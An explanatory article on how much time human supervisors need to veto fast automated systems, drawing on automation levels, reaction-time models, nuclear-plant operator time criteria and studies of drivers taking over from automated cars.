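# How Much Time People Need to Stop a Fast Automated System

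## Supervising a machine and vetoing what it does

Many automated systems do their job while a person watches and can stop, or veto, their actions. Aircraft autopilots, missile defences, trading programs and partly self-driving cars run this way. So do many AI agents, which take actions through tools, for instance by running commands or sending messages. A veto helps only if it takes effect before the harm does, so the value of supervision depends heavily on how much time the person needs to intervene and how much time is available.

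A hypothetical case shows most of the delays involved in a veto. A supervisor in the control room of a town's electricity network works beside a program that cuts power to single streets when a cable overheats. She gets a message that the program will disconnect Mill Street in ten seconds unless she presses a button marked HOLD. She is on the telephone and looks up after three seconds. She needs four more to read the message and remember that Mill Street has a dialysis clinic whose generator is away for repair, and another two to decide that a different street should be disconnected instead. She presses the button a second later, at the ten-second deadline. The program needs one more second to cancel the disconnection, so Mill Street loses power anyway.

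She had ten seconds of available time, measured from the first sign that the action was wrong to the last moment when stopping it would have prevented the harm. The required time, for her and the machinery together, was eleven seconds, so the time margin was minus one second. The ten seconds were also a latency budget, which had to cover noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping. The program's default at expiry, meaning what it does if nobody answers before the limit, was to proceed. The designers could have made it leave the street connected and risk the cable, but that might have been worse on another night.

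### Ten levels of automation

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals, gives instructions and watches, while a computer with its own sensors and motors runs the task for stretches at a time. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the idea for remotely operated undersea vehicles and arms. The report is known mostly for a scale of ten levels, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases the version that *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduced from Sheridan's work.

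| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking or leaving it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion when a limited time has run out | Vetoing within that time |
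| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Waiting for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Mill Street is at level 6. The scale doesn't specify how long the supervisor has to veto an action, though whether a veto is possible largely depends on it. If the ten seconds were cut to a twentieth of a second, the system would still be classed as level 6 but would in practice be at level 7, because the supervisor could only find out what had already happened.

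Dekker and Woods had a different objection, that the list doesn't specify how a supervisor should decide when to step in. A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Mill Street program did all four. The supervisor could veto the carrying out of an action, but she depended on the program to gather and analyse the information she had about the overheating cable.

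### Consent and exception

At level 5 of the scale, management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time. The same aircraft can use both. The flight computer of an Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enables it, but it will follow much of the rest of the programmed route without further approval.

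Management by exception is older than computers. Dekker and Woods traced it to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor. In 1911, Taylor advised managers to read only short summaries in which an assistant had marked anything unusual. In automated systems, a computer marks the exceptions instead.

Dekker and Woods studied what this arrangement would require of air traffic controllers. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes, then had them resolve invented incidents together, including radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. The controllers were in a double bind. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify it, reduced the airspace's capacity somewhat and made a good deal of work for themselves, but if they waited for better evidence, they had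 to take over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer that flags exceptions does not remove the bind, because somebody has to set its threshold, and Dekker and Woods expected that it would typically be set to flag problems too early or too late. Because the system did not exist yet, the study could not measure how often the dilemma would arise.

Their distinction between an anomaly and an exception explains part of the difficulty. An anomaly is a fault in the process itself, such as a hot cable. An exception is a judgement that the person or program responding to the anomaly is doing so badly. The Mill Street supervisor could detect the anomaly by reading a thermometer. To identify the exception, she had to work out what the program was about to do and why it was a poor idea, which took most of her ten seconds.

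A second vocabulary, common in law and policy, describes the human as in, on or out of the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines a human in the loop as someone with an active part in the system's operation, and a human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs without direct human intervention. Consent usually counts as "in the loop" and exception as "on the loop".

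The labels overstate how much control people have in some designs, though. Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups by what the human's answer can change, and they call a set-up "trivial monitoring" if the person can only let the machine carry on or halt it. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is in this category, even though it requires the driver's consent. They use "trivial" in a computational sense, and they regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role. But they expect such a passive role to be especially prone to fatigue, misplaced trust in the machine and a lack of nerve. Manheim and Homewood (2025) write in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some systems include a human to tick a box, with no provision for that person's judgement. Other systems, such as the fuel injection of a car engine, run too fast for anyone to supervise them as they work.

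### What a meaningful veto needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which human reviewers were present but made little difference. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. It adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time. When a veto must happen quickly, the most important conditions are authority, information, time and a working way to stop the system, and the veto fails if any one of these is missing.

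People who are formally allowed to override a system may be kept from doing so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used a program to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the formal right to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

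The information a supervisor needs must be present and easy to find. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a simulator experiment in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. On Mill Street, the message left out the clinic, and the supervisor used part of her available time remembering it.

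The time a supervisor needs depends on the judgement. The EDPS compares checking whether a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether it shows a driving offence, which takes longer. Chiodo and colleagues count insufficient reaction time and late notification as failures of the process, separate from failures of the human. The distinction matters for blame, because a supervisor who fails to make a ten-second judgement in three seconds has not been careless.

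Pilots can fail to stop an autopilot even with their hands on the controls. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. As Olson recounts, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots kept pushing to descend, and on that version of the aircraft, force on the control column did not override the autopilot. Disengaging the autopilot would have worked, but the pilots did not realize they had to. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

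To work, a stop must therefore be easy to find and understand under pressure. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, asks for controls that start and end an intervention quickly and robustly, and prefers interruptions after which the machine can resume. His example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past. Such a pause probably also eases the double bind a little, since a supervisor who would lose only a few seconds by being wrong can act on weaker evidence.

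### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

A supervisor needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The Mill Street supervisor perceived a street name and a countdown, comprehended that the street contained a clinic without a generator, and projected that the dialysis machines would stop. A veto requires all three levels because it is meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

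People can read a number correctly and still misunderstand what it means. The crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 meant to set the angle of their descent. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the number they entered set a rate of descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Looking at the number again would not have helped, because the crew were wrong about what it measured. Olson calls this a mode error.

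Awareness also takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. One proposed remedy is to automate only part of the work, since people who keep doing some of it should find it easier to keep track of the rest. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task for this reason.

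### Reflexes and attention

Next to all this the hand is quick. A person who waits for a light and presses a single button when it comes on needs about 0.2 seconds, the simple reaction time. With more than one possible response it takes longer, and the psychologist William Hick found the pattern in 1952 with up to ten lamps and ten matching keys. Reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options:

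T = a + b · log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. With typical values of 0.05 seconds for a and 0.15 for b, one option takes 0.20 seconds, two take 0.29, four take 0.40 and eight take 0.53, so the time always less than doubles when the number of options doubles.

Hick's law predicts how quickly people choose among familiar responses to a clear signal, but not how long they take to judge whether a proposed action is a mistake. It can still be used to estimate how much time a simpler control would save. Replacing eight buttons with one saves about a third of a second, which is a lot if people have one second to respond and almost nothing if they have ten. People who miss a ten-second limit rarely miss it because they were slow to press a button.

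Attention is more likely to be the problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint echoes late in a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. About 24 times an hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report each double jump. They missed around 15 per cent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

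Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Mackworth's figures alone support a weaker claim, because his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the clock's jumps at the end. But they knew to expect a signal every few minutes, while the supervisor of a good automated system may wait months for one. Bainbridge's conclusion is therefore plausible for supervisors, even though the clock experiment does not prove it.

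### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. But operators usually have to take over when the process is misbehaving in some unusual way, so they need more skill than average when automation has given them little practice. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct.

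Designers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and then, ironically, they ask a person to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge thinks the person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Evidence from aviation fits her account. Olson reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots took wrong actions less often but more often failed to act when action was necessary.

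She recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice for operators, alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, and well-rehearsed first responses that give operators time to think. She also observed that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience on the job. She saw no role for a human response to failures that run their course within a few seconds. She thought a process that can fail that fast needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

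## Adding up the time a veto takes

A veto has six stages, from the first sign of trouble until the machine has stopped. On Mill Street they took eleven seconds, one second longer than the time available.

| Stage | What has to happen | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person, sensor or program picks up the sign | 0 s (the message was the sign) |
| Alert | The sign reaches the supervisor and she notices it | 3 s |
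| Understanding | She works out what will happen and why it matters | 4 s |
| Decision | She settles on a response | 2 s |
| Action | She presses the button | 1 s |
| Stopping | The machine carries out the stop | 1 s |

The split is useful because each stage has its own remedies. A louder alarm might have saved the supervisor three seconds, but it would not have helped her learn about the clinic. If she had been watching several programs at once, time in a queue would have lengthened the alert stage.

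Saving a second in any stage improves the margin by a second, so engineers can gain as much from a faster stopping mechanism as from a faster supervisor, and the mechanism is often easier to change. If the program could have cancelled the disconnection instantly, the margin would have been zero instead of minus one second.

### Why the average is a poor limit

Those eleven seconds are for one supervisor on one night. On another night she might have been looking at the screen, or she might have been out of the room. Response times are skewed because they can't fall below zero but have almost no upper limit. Drivers' take-over times also vary widely.

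Engineers often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It suits cases where confusion or distraction multiplies a person's response time instead of adding a fixed delay. The chance that a veto arrives in time is then:

P(success) = Φ(ln(available time / median required time) / σ)

Half of all responses take less than the median required time. σ measures the spread, and a larger σ means a longer tail of slow responses. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations from the mean into the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2.33) is 0.99.

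In this example, a hypothetical supervisor's veto times are lognormal, with a median of 8 seconds and a σ of 0.6. The probability that the supervisor completes a veto within a ten-second window is Φ(ln(10/8)/0.6) = Φ(0.37), or about 0.65. The same calculation works for other windows.

| Available time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 s | 50% |
| 10 s | 65% |
| 20 s | 94% |
| 32 s | 99% |
| 51 s | 99.9% |

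The mean of these response times is 9.6 seconds, which is above the median because the slowest responses raise it. If a designer set the limit at ten seconds, just above the mean, the supervisor would still miss it more than a third of the time. Increasing the share of responses that arrive within the limit from 99 to 99.9 per cent requires another 19 seconds, more than twice the median response time.

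Consistency matters as much as speed here. Halving the median to 4 seconds would cut the time needed for 99 per cent success from 32 seconds to about 16. Halving σ to 0.3 while keeping the median at 8 seconds would have the same effect. An alert that rarely confuses anyone may therefore help as much as one that people usually understand twice as fast.

The formula assumes that every response arrives eventually, which is a serious weakness. It implies that the invented supervisor, given two minutes, would fail about three times in a million. That is hard to believe, because she might have left the building, or misread the message and be sure that nothing is wrong. Extra time doesn't help a supervisor who has misread the message unless something makes her look again. A realistic estimate needs a separate allowance for such failures. If she misunderstands 2 per cent of alerts and never corrects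 herself, no time limit will raise her success rate above 98 per cent.

### Harm with a deadline and harm that accumulates

The calculation so far assumes that the action can't be undone after a certain point. For example, if a program deletes the only copy of a file, a veto that arrives a second later can't restore it.

Some harm accumulates while the machine runs, as the trading firm Knight Capital's losses did in 2012. The total is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the delay, so even a late veto prevents further harm. If a faulty valve spills five litres a second, stopping it after 8 seconds limits the spill to 40 litres, and stopping it after 32 seconds limits it to 160.

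For this kind of harm, the average is the right number to use. If the rate is steady at five litres a second, a mean delay of 9.6 seconds gives a mean spill of 48 litres. If the rate climbs with time, slow responses account for a disproportionate share of the spill, and the tail matters again. Designers can also reduce the rate itself. A narrower pipe that passes only one litre a second reduces the loss as much as a supervisor who reacts five times faster, and it works even when she is distracted.

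Some harm is of both kinds. A reactor that has lost its cooling can boil away water for hours while the damage is still avoidable, but once the fuel overheats, the damage can't be undone.

### How nuclear engineers measure the two times

Nuclear engineers have formally accounted for the time operators have and the time they need for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began addressing the issue in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, plants of that period relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. At some plants, staff had to switch the emergency cooling system between modes by hand after a pipe broke, and the time they had to do so depended on the size of the break.

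The industry standard that followed, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum operator response times that designers had to assume. Designers used these times to decide whether they could leave an action to a person or had to automate it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track the times they rely on.

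The fullest account of how to check such times is the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers jobs that staff do by hand outside the control room in response to a fire, such as opening a valve that the fire has closed. The NRC considers an action feasible if a crew completes it within the available time in one attempt out of three, but reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions.

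To test an action, engineers first calculate the available time from how the fire would develop and how the plant's temperatures and pressures would change. A randomly selected crew is then timed carrying out the action, from the alarm to the check that it has worked. The NRC warns against making the test easier than a real fire. Tools should be in their usual places, a valve wheel that tends to be stiff should be left stiff, and managers should not pick only from the crews with the most recent training.

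Even a drill conducted honestly leaves out things that can slow people in a real fire, such as smoke, shouting, water on the floor, hoses across the route and doors that have failed locked. In 2004 a panel of experts considered how much time to add for such delays, and its work suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover them. The NRC published the reasoning but did not make the doubling a requirement.

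The protection gained by doubling the drill time depends on the spread, σ. If the drill crew were a median crew, twice its time would be enough for 88 per cent of responses with a σ of 0.6, and 99 per cent with a σ of 0.3.

Guidelines that the NRC issued in 2012 with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity industry, express the margin as a percentage:

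time margin = (available time − required time) / required time × 100%

In an example from the NRC, irreversible damage is six hours away when an accident begins, and the alarm for a particular valve comes after 90 minutes. The crew then has four and a half hours to align the valve. The quickest crews do it in 15 to 20 minutes, and all 65 crews on record have done it within 35. The NRC tells analysts to use the 35 minutes, which gives a margin of about 670 per cent.

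The same guidelines include a quick method for turning margins into failure probabilities. In the most favourable table for control-room work, a margin of at least 100 per cent gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and a margin of 50 to 99 per cent gives 5 in 1,000. Below 50 per cent, analysts assume that the action fails. Several tables for harder conditions raise that cut-off to 100 per cent. A supervisor who needs ten seconds and has fourteen has a margin of 40 per cent, so analysts would assume that she fails. The method is deliberately harsh because a small error in either estimate could use up her four spare seconds.

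### Thirty minutes without an operator

Some regulators expect a nuclear plant to get through the opening minutes of an accident without its operators, which avoids having to estimate how fast people can respond. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies a period of about 30 minutes in which safety should not depend on operator action. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes for existing reactors and requires a justification for any exception. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant as examples of suitable minimum times.

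The time limits do not all start at the same point. WENRA counts from the event that begins the accident, while ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication that a safety system is needed. If a pipe breaks at noon and the alarm sounds at 12.05, WENRA's half-hour ends at 12.30 and ONR's at 12.35. The difference is small in most accidents, but if a system is slow to detect its own faults, much of a limit that starts with the fault could pass before the alarm sounds.

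ONR's timeline covers the same steps as the six stages. The plant takes some time to detect the fault and raise the alarm. The operators then notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out. They must finish early enough for the safety system to do its job, which may also take time. Analysts count no operator action before 30 minutes, even if they estimate that the operators will be ready to act after 12. If they estimate 40 minutes, they use 40.

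ONR justifies the half-hour on the grounds that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and do not yet know what has happened. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from measurements of operators. The rule requires designers to install automatic systems with enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to keep the plant safe for that half-hour.

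During the half hour, operators may start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. The half-hour period applies only to the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. For other purposes, such as estimating a plant's overall risk, analysts use their best estimate of when people would act.

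ONR accepts that some people can respond much sooner. Its example is a crane driver who is already watching the load and has only a few, easily recognised faults to deal with. The remedy is always to stop the crane. The Mill Street supervisor also had a simple button, but her attention was elsewhere and pressing it was not always right. ONR also warns inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one, since training, procedures and the design of the controls matter too.

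### How well the curves match real crews

Analysts use time-reliability curves to estimate how often a crew would be too slow, which a fixed half-hour can't show. These curves give the probability that a crew has still not responded a given time after the alarm. A widely used version, HCR/ORE (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments), applies the lognormal model to the time crews take to diagnose a problem and choose a response. Analysts then add a separate probability that the crew makes a mistake carrying out the response.

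The experiments in its name covered 40 accident scenarios, according to Kohlhepp's (2005) thesis on human reliability methods. EPRI observed real operating crews in full-scale simulators and recorded their timings and the steps they took. Researchers had proposed a curve beforehand and then modified it to match the results, so its fit to those crews is weak evidence that it would predict how other crews perform.

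Outsiders cannot easily check the fit either. In its 2006 review, *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, the NRC objected that the simulator data behind the curve's assumed shape were not public. It still counted the use of real measurements as a strength, and expected reasonable results from plants that run enough of their own simulations and whose crews fit the assumed distribution. But running enough simulations is difficult, and analysts who can't do so use operators' estimates or results from other plants instead.

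More simulator runs would help most with the middle of the curve. Even if 65 crews out of 65 finish in time, as in the valve example, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing by trial alone that 99 per cent of crews finish in time would take about 300 crews with no failures. Estimates of rare failures therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are few observations or none.

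The failure rates are also sensitive to small errors in the inputs. With a median of 8 seconds and a window of 32, a σ of 0.6 gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent, while a σ of 0.4 gives about 0.03 per cent. Judgement is an unreliable way to choose between such values. Kohlhepp reports that experts' estimates of timing often proved wrong when crews tried the scenarios in a simulator. Crews sometimes struggled with scenarios the experts had expected to be easy, and sometimes performed complicated actions without error.

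A deeper objection is that the curve treats time as a stand-in for every cause of failure. The NRC's review found no systematic way in HCR/ORE to identify why a crew might misdiagnose an accident, so the method is of limited help in preventing misdiagnosis. It also produces implausibly low failure rates when the available time is long, as it did for the invented supervisor with two minutes.

EPRI developed a second method partly to set a minimum for those rates. Analysts answer questions about the situation, such as whether the instruments are accurate and whether the crew has practised with faulty ones. According to the NRC's fire guidelines, if a fire has damaged some of the instruments and the written procedures give no warning, the method assigns a 5 per cent chance of failure to a crew with relevant training and 50 per cent to a crew without it. A longer deadline does not change those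 starting figures, though analysts may lower them if a colleague would have time to catch the error. The percentages rest on limited data, but the method at least distinguishes mistakes from slow responses.

Two larger projects compared the predictions of several reliability methods with the performance of real crews in simulators. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes both, and Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) report on the American one in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. However, the comparisons do not test the lognormal curve on its own, because the American teams that used HCR/ORE combined it with other methods and with their own judgement about the inputs.

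Another approach is to measure the parts of a response separately. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) studies how long operators take to complete the elementary steps of a task, so that a simulation can combine those steps into a whole response. The simulation must include the spread of times for each step as well as the average. If each of the six stages of a veto finished within its allotted time in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would do so in only 74 per cent of cases. The veto could still succeed in some of the remaining cases, but only if the supervisor or the machine made up the lost time in another stage.

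## How long drivers need to understand the road again

A driver whose automated car meets something it can't handle usually has seconds to respond, whereas nuclear regulators can give operators half an hour. In conditionally automated driving (level 3), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver reads or watches a film, but the driver must resume control when the car gives a take-over request. Unlike a level 2 driver, who has to watch the road throughout, a level 3 driver may know nothing about the surrounding traffic when the request comes.

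### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does something absorbing, such as a task on a tablet, while the simulated car drives itself. The car gives a take-over request a fixed number of seconds before a hazard. Researchers measure the take-over time, which is the time from the request to the volunteer's first deliberate steering or braking.

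In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. To keep the volunteers from watching the road, the researchers told them the automated system was flawless and gave them a demanding visual task with a running score. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the volunteers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

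The researchers counted an input as deliberate once the driver had turned the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its range, thresholds that many later studies adopted. With five seconds' warning, drivers who braked took 2.1 seconds on average to do so, and those who steered took 2.3. With seven seconds' warning, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7 seconds.

These times leave only a small margin once the braking distance is included. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second. If hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 69 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. Those 2.1 seconds are the stopping stage of the latency budget, and they leave the driver 2.9 of the five seconds, or 4.9 of the seven, for everything else. Drivers who braked therefore had, on average, about 0.9 seconds to spare in the first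 case and 1.8 in the second. Swerving takes less room, and the next lane was free in this experiment, but the drivers had to find out that it was free.

### First responses in 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long drivers chose to take when nothing was urgent.

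Much of the variation depends on the conditions. The table gives average differences between conditions that researchers compared within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
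| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Request given instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Using a handheld device delays a driver's take-over much more than watching a film on a fixed screen, probably because the driver has to put the device down and move both arms. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind delayed take-over, and that tasks also occupying the hands delayed it more. Zhang and colleagues suggest a mounted display for drivers who want to do something else, and no handheld tasks where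 a take-over could be urgent.

Practice makes the overall average look better than it should. In 92 of the 129 studies, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from drivers who had recently practised. By contrast, the owner of a reliable automated car might go months between urgent requests.

Age had no consistent effect on take-over times, even in studies that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70. One explanation Zhang and colleagues offer is that these times depend more on how urgently people want to respond than on how fast they can. Older drivers react more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

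The average also leaves out volunteers in these experiments who never responded before the simulated collision, because they had no response time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much warning is safe, because crashes may come from extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Hands before understanding

Take-over times measure only the driver's first action. In the BMW simulator, drivers looked up from the task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, but first looked in a mirror after about 3 seconds. Many probably braked or steered before they knew what was beside or behind them. Only a minority of those who moved into the next lane, which happened to be empty, looked over their shoulder, whichever warning they had.

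Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how knowledge of the traffic builds up. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around. After each clip, the viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

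Viewers counted the cars more accurately as clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and located them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. It makes sense that speed takes longest, since a viewer has to find a car before watching whether it is catching up. But this is awkward for drivers, because the safety of a lane change depends largely on how fast the car behind is approaching.

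Drivers may need less than twenty seconds to spot the most dangerous cars. No car in the clips was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the viewer's own, and a larger difference should be easier to see. In other respects the task was easier than a real take-over, because the viewers were watching from the start, had nothing to put down and did not have to decide or do anything. Viewers who said they had had enough time were not noticeably more accurate, so a driver's feeling of being ready is weak evidence of being ready.

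Some hazards are still hidden when the driver looks up, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds between resuming control and reaching a place where such a threat might appear. They needed at least 8 seconds to be as good at noticing hidden threats as people who had been driving all along.

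Steering takes even longer to become steady. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds of manual control, then a burst of them, and their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. When looking away had triggered the switch, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

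These drivers had no obstacle to avoid in the first minute, and the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane. Forty seconds is therefore how long they took to recover when they had no need to hurry, and an alert driver could certainly brake sooner. But this slow recovery means that a driver who has just dealt with one hazard may be badly placed for a second one 15 seconds later.

### Why shorter warnings bring faster but worse responses

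Drivers respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 25 studies, in which Eriksson and Stanton give the average response time for the four most common warnings.

| Warning before the hazard or system limit | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

EE World Online reports that drivers in an experiment by the same two researchers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no urgency. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the median difference between relaxed and hurried take-overs at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

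Drivers use extra time to check the mirrors, adjust their seat and decide what to do, and they skip some of these steps when they have less. In the BMW experiment, a shorter warning led to more braking and fewer clean lane changes. Gold and colleagues interpret the braking as a way to gain time. Braking is sensible when a driver doesn't yet understand the situation, but it endangers anyone following closely. With five seconds' warning, the pressure led three drivers to stop completely or swerve onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to.

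Cars also moved more violently when drivers took over from automation than when people had been driving by hand. With five seconds' warning, peak acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared after automated driving and 2.9 after manual driving. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. These differences between automated and manual driving were statistically significant, although the manual groups had only five and eight people. The difference between five and seven seconds' warning was not significant, so it could have been chance.

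The evidence against very short warnings is clearer. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which only a few drivers given 2 seconds' warning got safely past a hazard, while those given 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. An extra two seconds probably matters more when the warning is short.

A fast take-over is poor evidence of a safe one. An alarm that cuts the average take-over time by half a second may help drivers understand the danger, or may only frighten them into braking. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating the direction of the hazard did not make drivers take over faster, but such alerts might still help them choose the right response.

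Designers can't solve the problem just by warning drivers much earlier. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, proposes that take-over quality rises with warning time, peaks and then slowly declines. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may treat it as a false alarm and go back to watching a film, losing the benefit of the early warning.

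The decline is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues describe experiments that could test it. The studies they cite disagree about where the peak might be. One tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 seconds was an acceptable balance between safety and efficiency. In another, older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. The studies disagree partly about what counts as a good take-over, since the first gave weight to efficiency and the second relied on how drivers felt.

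### The takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues divide the warning into two parts:

warning time = predicted take-over time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is time that designers add after the driver's expected first input. It allows for error in that prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre without rushing. Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer in ten studies by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended warning time. The takeover time, which is what most experiments set out to measure, averaged 2.65 seconds. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice as long.

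Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) seem to have changed their view of the buffer as their work developed. In a draft of the review, they expected a good buffer to be a small positive number.

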